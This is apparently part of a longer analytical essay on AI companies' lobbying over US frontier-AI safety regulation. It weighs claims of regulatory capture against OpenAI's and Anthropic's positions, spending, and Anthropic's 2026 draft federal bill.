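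The new position also allowed OpenAI to oppose particular rules. Lehane based his proposal on an earlier OpenAI blueprint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had explained in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would measure danger, set thresholds or qualify assessors. Lehane now wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acted, and said that OpenAI supported the independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that OpenAI and Google opposed the bill's AI provisions, while Anthropic and safety groups supported them. OpenAI may have changed its position, or it may have supported only the audits.

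### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's requests have been more consistent. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a Republican proposal to ban state AI rules for ten years and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports his argument that the leading companies already published much of the information such a standard would require, but might have less incentive to do so as their models became more powerful. This resembles the invented example, in which each firm would drop its safeguard unless a law stopped both from doing so.

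When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The bill would therefore cost Anthropic little, and would stop a competitor from saving money by doing less.

By June 2026, Anthropic was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer sufficient and that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous releases. This proposal went beyond formalising existing practice, since no company can give the government that power over its competitors.

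### Money on both sides

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Some of its lobbying has little to do with safety. It spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year promoting policies that favour data centres, which it needs to run its models.

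In February 2026 the company also gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the pro-regulation Public First network. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the group.

Other parts of the industry spent more on the opposite side. Leading the Future, the rival network, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. OpenAI was therefore asking Congress for mandatory rules while its president was funding a campaign against candidates who wanted strict ones. The group does say it wants a national AI framework, but mainly as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws.

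Meta put $65 million into its own political groups, then withdrew $25 million during the campaign, according to a reporter quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The remaining $40 million was twice Anthropic's February donation. If large AI companies and their investors all saw strict regulation as a way to protect themselves, it would be odd for them to spend so much fighting it. They may disagree about what is good for them, just as firm B in the example would pay to defeat a law that firm A wanted.

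### The accusation of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on why he found AI progress frightening. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

Amodei replied a week later that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that the main requirements of SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The second point is much stronger. A start-up that buys access to Claude is a customer, but one that trains its own frontier model is a competitor, and Anthropic could want to help the first kind and hinder the second. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the exemption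 covers nearly all start-ups of both kinds.

Trump raised a different objection on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN. This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation, because a rule that bankrupts the leading companies doesn't protect them. Trump may have meant that no company could sincerely want such regulation, but a firm can sincerely ask for a costly rule if the rule also binds its competitors, especially if the firm fears an accident that would cost it more.

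Other critics close to the White House made an argument more like Sacks's. NDTV reported that they accused the companies of wanting rules to protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. Lehane had tried to answer this in his post. He wrote that the rules should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not to start-ups or researchers "operating nowhere near the frontier", and should not become a way to restrict openly released models.

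That answer is incomplete, because OpenAI wants the requirements to depend on what a model can do, so a small company would probably face them once its models caught up. This makes sense for safety, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it. But newcomers would also have to bear the full cost of regulation just as they began to compete with OpenAI.

### Testing the charge on Anthropic's draft bill

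Politico revealed Anthropic's draft federal bill on 16 October 2026. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented proposals from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June. The draft is a good test of the charge of regulatory capture because a company reveals more about what it wants by writing a bill than by endorsing someone else's. The draft is weaker than the framework in several places.

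| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Government explores licensing them, and could rate them and assign them at random | They register with the Commerce Department but need no licence |
| Stopping a model | Several options, including bans on new releases if an evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe | Commerce must persuade a judge that the risk is imminent and very large |
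| State laws | No override unless federal rules match the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

#### Who has to comply

The framework's rules apply only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Such a developer must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million, or annual spending on AI research above $1 billion. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, mentioned a revenue threshold of about $100 million. Raising it to $500 million exempts more small competitors, which is the opposite of what one would expect if Sacks's accusation were true.

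The main exception is a newcomer with rich investors, which could spend $1 billion a year on research before it earned much. If compliance cost it $20 million a year, or 2 percent of its research budget, the expense would be annoying but probably wouldn't determine whether the company survived.

#### Outside review

Outside review would burden Anthropic. Evaluators would regularly examine the company and its models and have to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by thezvi, thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. But Anthropic already publishes regular Risk Reports and has piloted outside reviews, so it would have less to change than a competitor that does neither.

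The companies could also pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock warned that without government licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic itself had warned about "evaluator shopping" in June. This weakness would help careless developers at least as much as Anthropic, so it would be strange for Anthropic to want it if its aim were to burden rivals.

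#### Blocking a model

The draft protects Anthropic most clearly in its rules on stopping a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the risk passed the draft's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously hurt, and explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, complained that the judge would be required to consider the harm to the developer but not the harm of leaving the model alone. He thought the draft could make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

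Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the figures came from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define which risks a developer must assess and report on, so a high threshold only limits paperwork. In Anthropic's draft, the same figures would limit when the government could act. An attack that shut down 90 hospitals at a cost of $10 million each would fall below the threshold if it seriously injured no more than 50 people. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

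The draft is tougher than the framework in one respect, because a judge could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally as well as from releasing it. Cimino said Anthropic had added this provision after the summer's incidents.

Anthropic had good reason to want limits on officials' power. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the company and the Commerce Department forced two of its models offline. According to CNA, the draft would stop every other federal agency from suspending a model. But Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) reported that the draft would preserve the government's powers under other laws, and Cimino said these included export controls. If so, the draft wouldn't prevent another order like the one on Claude Fable 5.

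Bullock thought that even someone who took AI safety seriously might want to limit these powers, because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. This concern explains the high bar better than a plan to crush competitors does, since OpenAI and Google would get the same protection. But the high bar would also protect companies from a president with good reasons to intervene.

#### Overriding state law

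Replacing several state regimes with one federal regime would save all the large developers money. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed the framework's test for overriding state laws. He said the draft was weaker than the framework, and weaker than existing state laws on matters such as internal use and reporting deadlines.

According to thezvi, Cimino answered that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left the states free to regulate. He pointed out that the draft already allowed state laws on children, whistleblowers and liability. He also promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models.

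The draft therefore supports a different accusation of regulatory capture from the one Sacks made. It would impose requirements on Anthropic's largest competitors, many of which Anthropic already meets voluntarily. Its protections would mostly limit what federal and state officials could do to any large developer. This would benefit the regulated companies but do little to keep start-ups out of the market.

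### Whether company support helps a bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few days before California's legislature passed it. Supporters could cite the endorsement when critics called the bill unworkable, but the bill also required much less of companies than SB 1047 had. It is hard to say whether Anthropic's support or the lighter requirements mattered more to legislators.

OpenAI's endorsements in September 2026 are easier to judge because the legislature had already passed all four California bills. Governor Newsom signed two of them, on independent assessments and AI auditors, the same day OpenAI announced its support, according to The Business Times. The endorsements can't have changed any legislator's vote, and they came very late to change the governor's mind. If OpenAI had lobbied against some of these bills, they passed despite its opposition.

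Corporate approval can also give a bill's opponents something to attack. When Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their discussion draft in June, the consumer group Public Citizen called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. The group's main complaint was about state laws, so it would probably have opposed the draft anyway, but mentioning Big Tech let it make that complaint in a way people could understand without reading 269 pages. On the right, Sacks similarly used Anthropic's support for regulation to discredit state laws.

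Safety advocates were just as critical of Anthropic's own draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the access it gave evaluators, but objected that companies would write their own safety standards and could later loosen them, according to Exame. Brad Carson runs that group and also co-founded Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund. In Yandle's terms, Baptists with financial ties to the bootleggers still objected to their bill. This weakens the claim that safety groups simply serve Anthropic's interests.

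Companies may have had more influence on what bills contain than on whether they pass. Senators John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) were working on a bill that Semafor described as the only one with a chance before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on the unpublished text. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a deal on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

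The report is second-hand, but those demands match Anthropic's draft, which has strong disclosure rules and tight limits on officials. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. If Anthropic's objections contributed to the delay, one of the industry's most prominent supporters of regulation helped hold up a bill because it disliked the enforcement provisions.

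The election has since reduced what Anthropic can offer in exchange for the rules it wants. The Legal 500 considers a federal override of state AI laws far less likely under a Democratic Congress, so the new majority has less reason to accept weak enforcement in that bargain.
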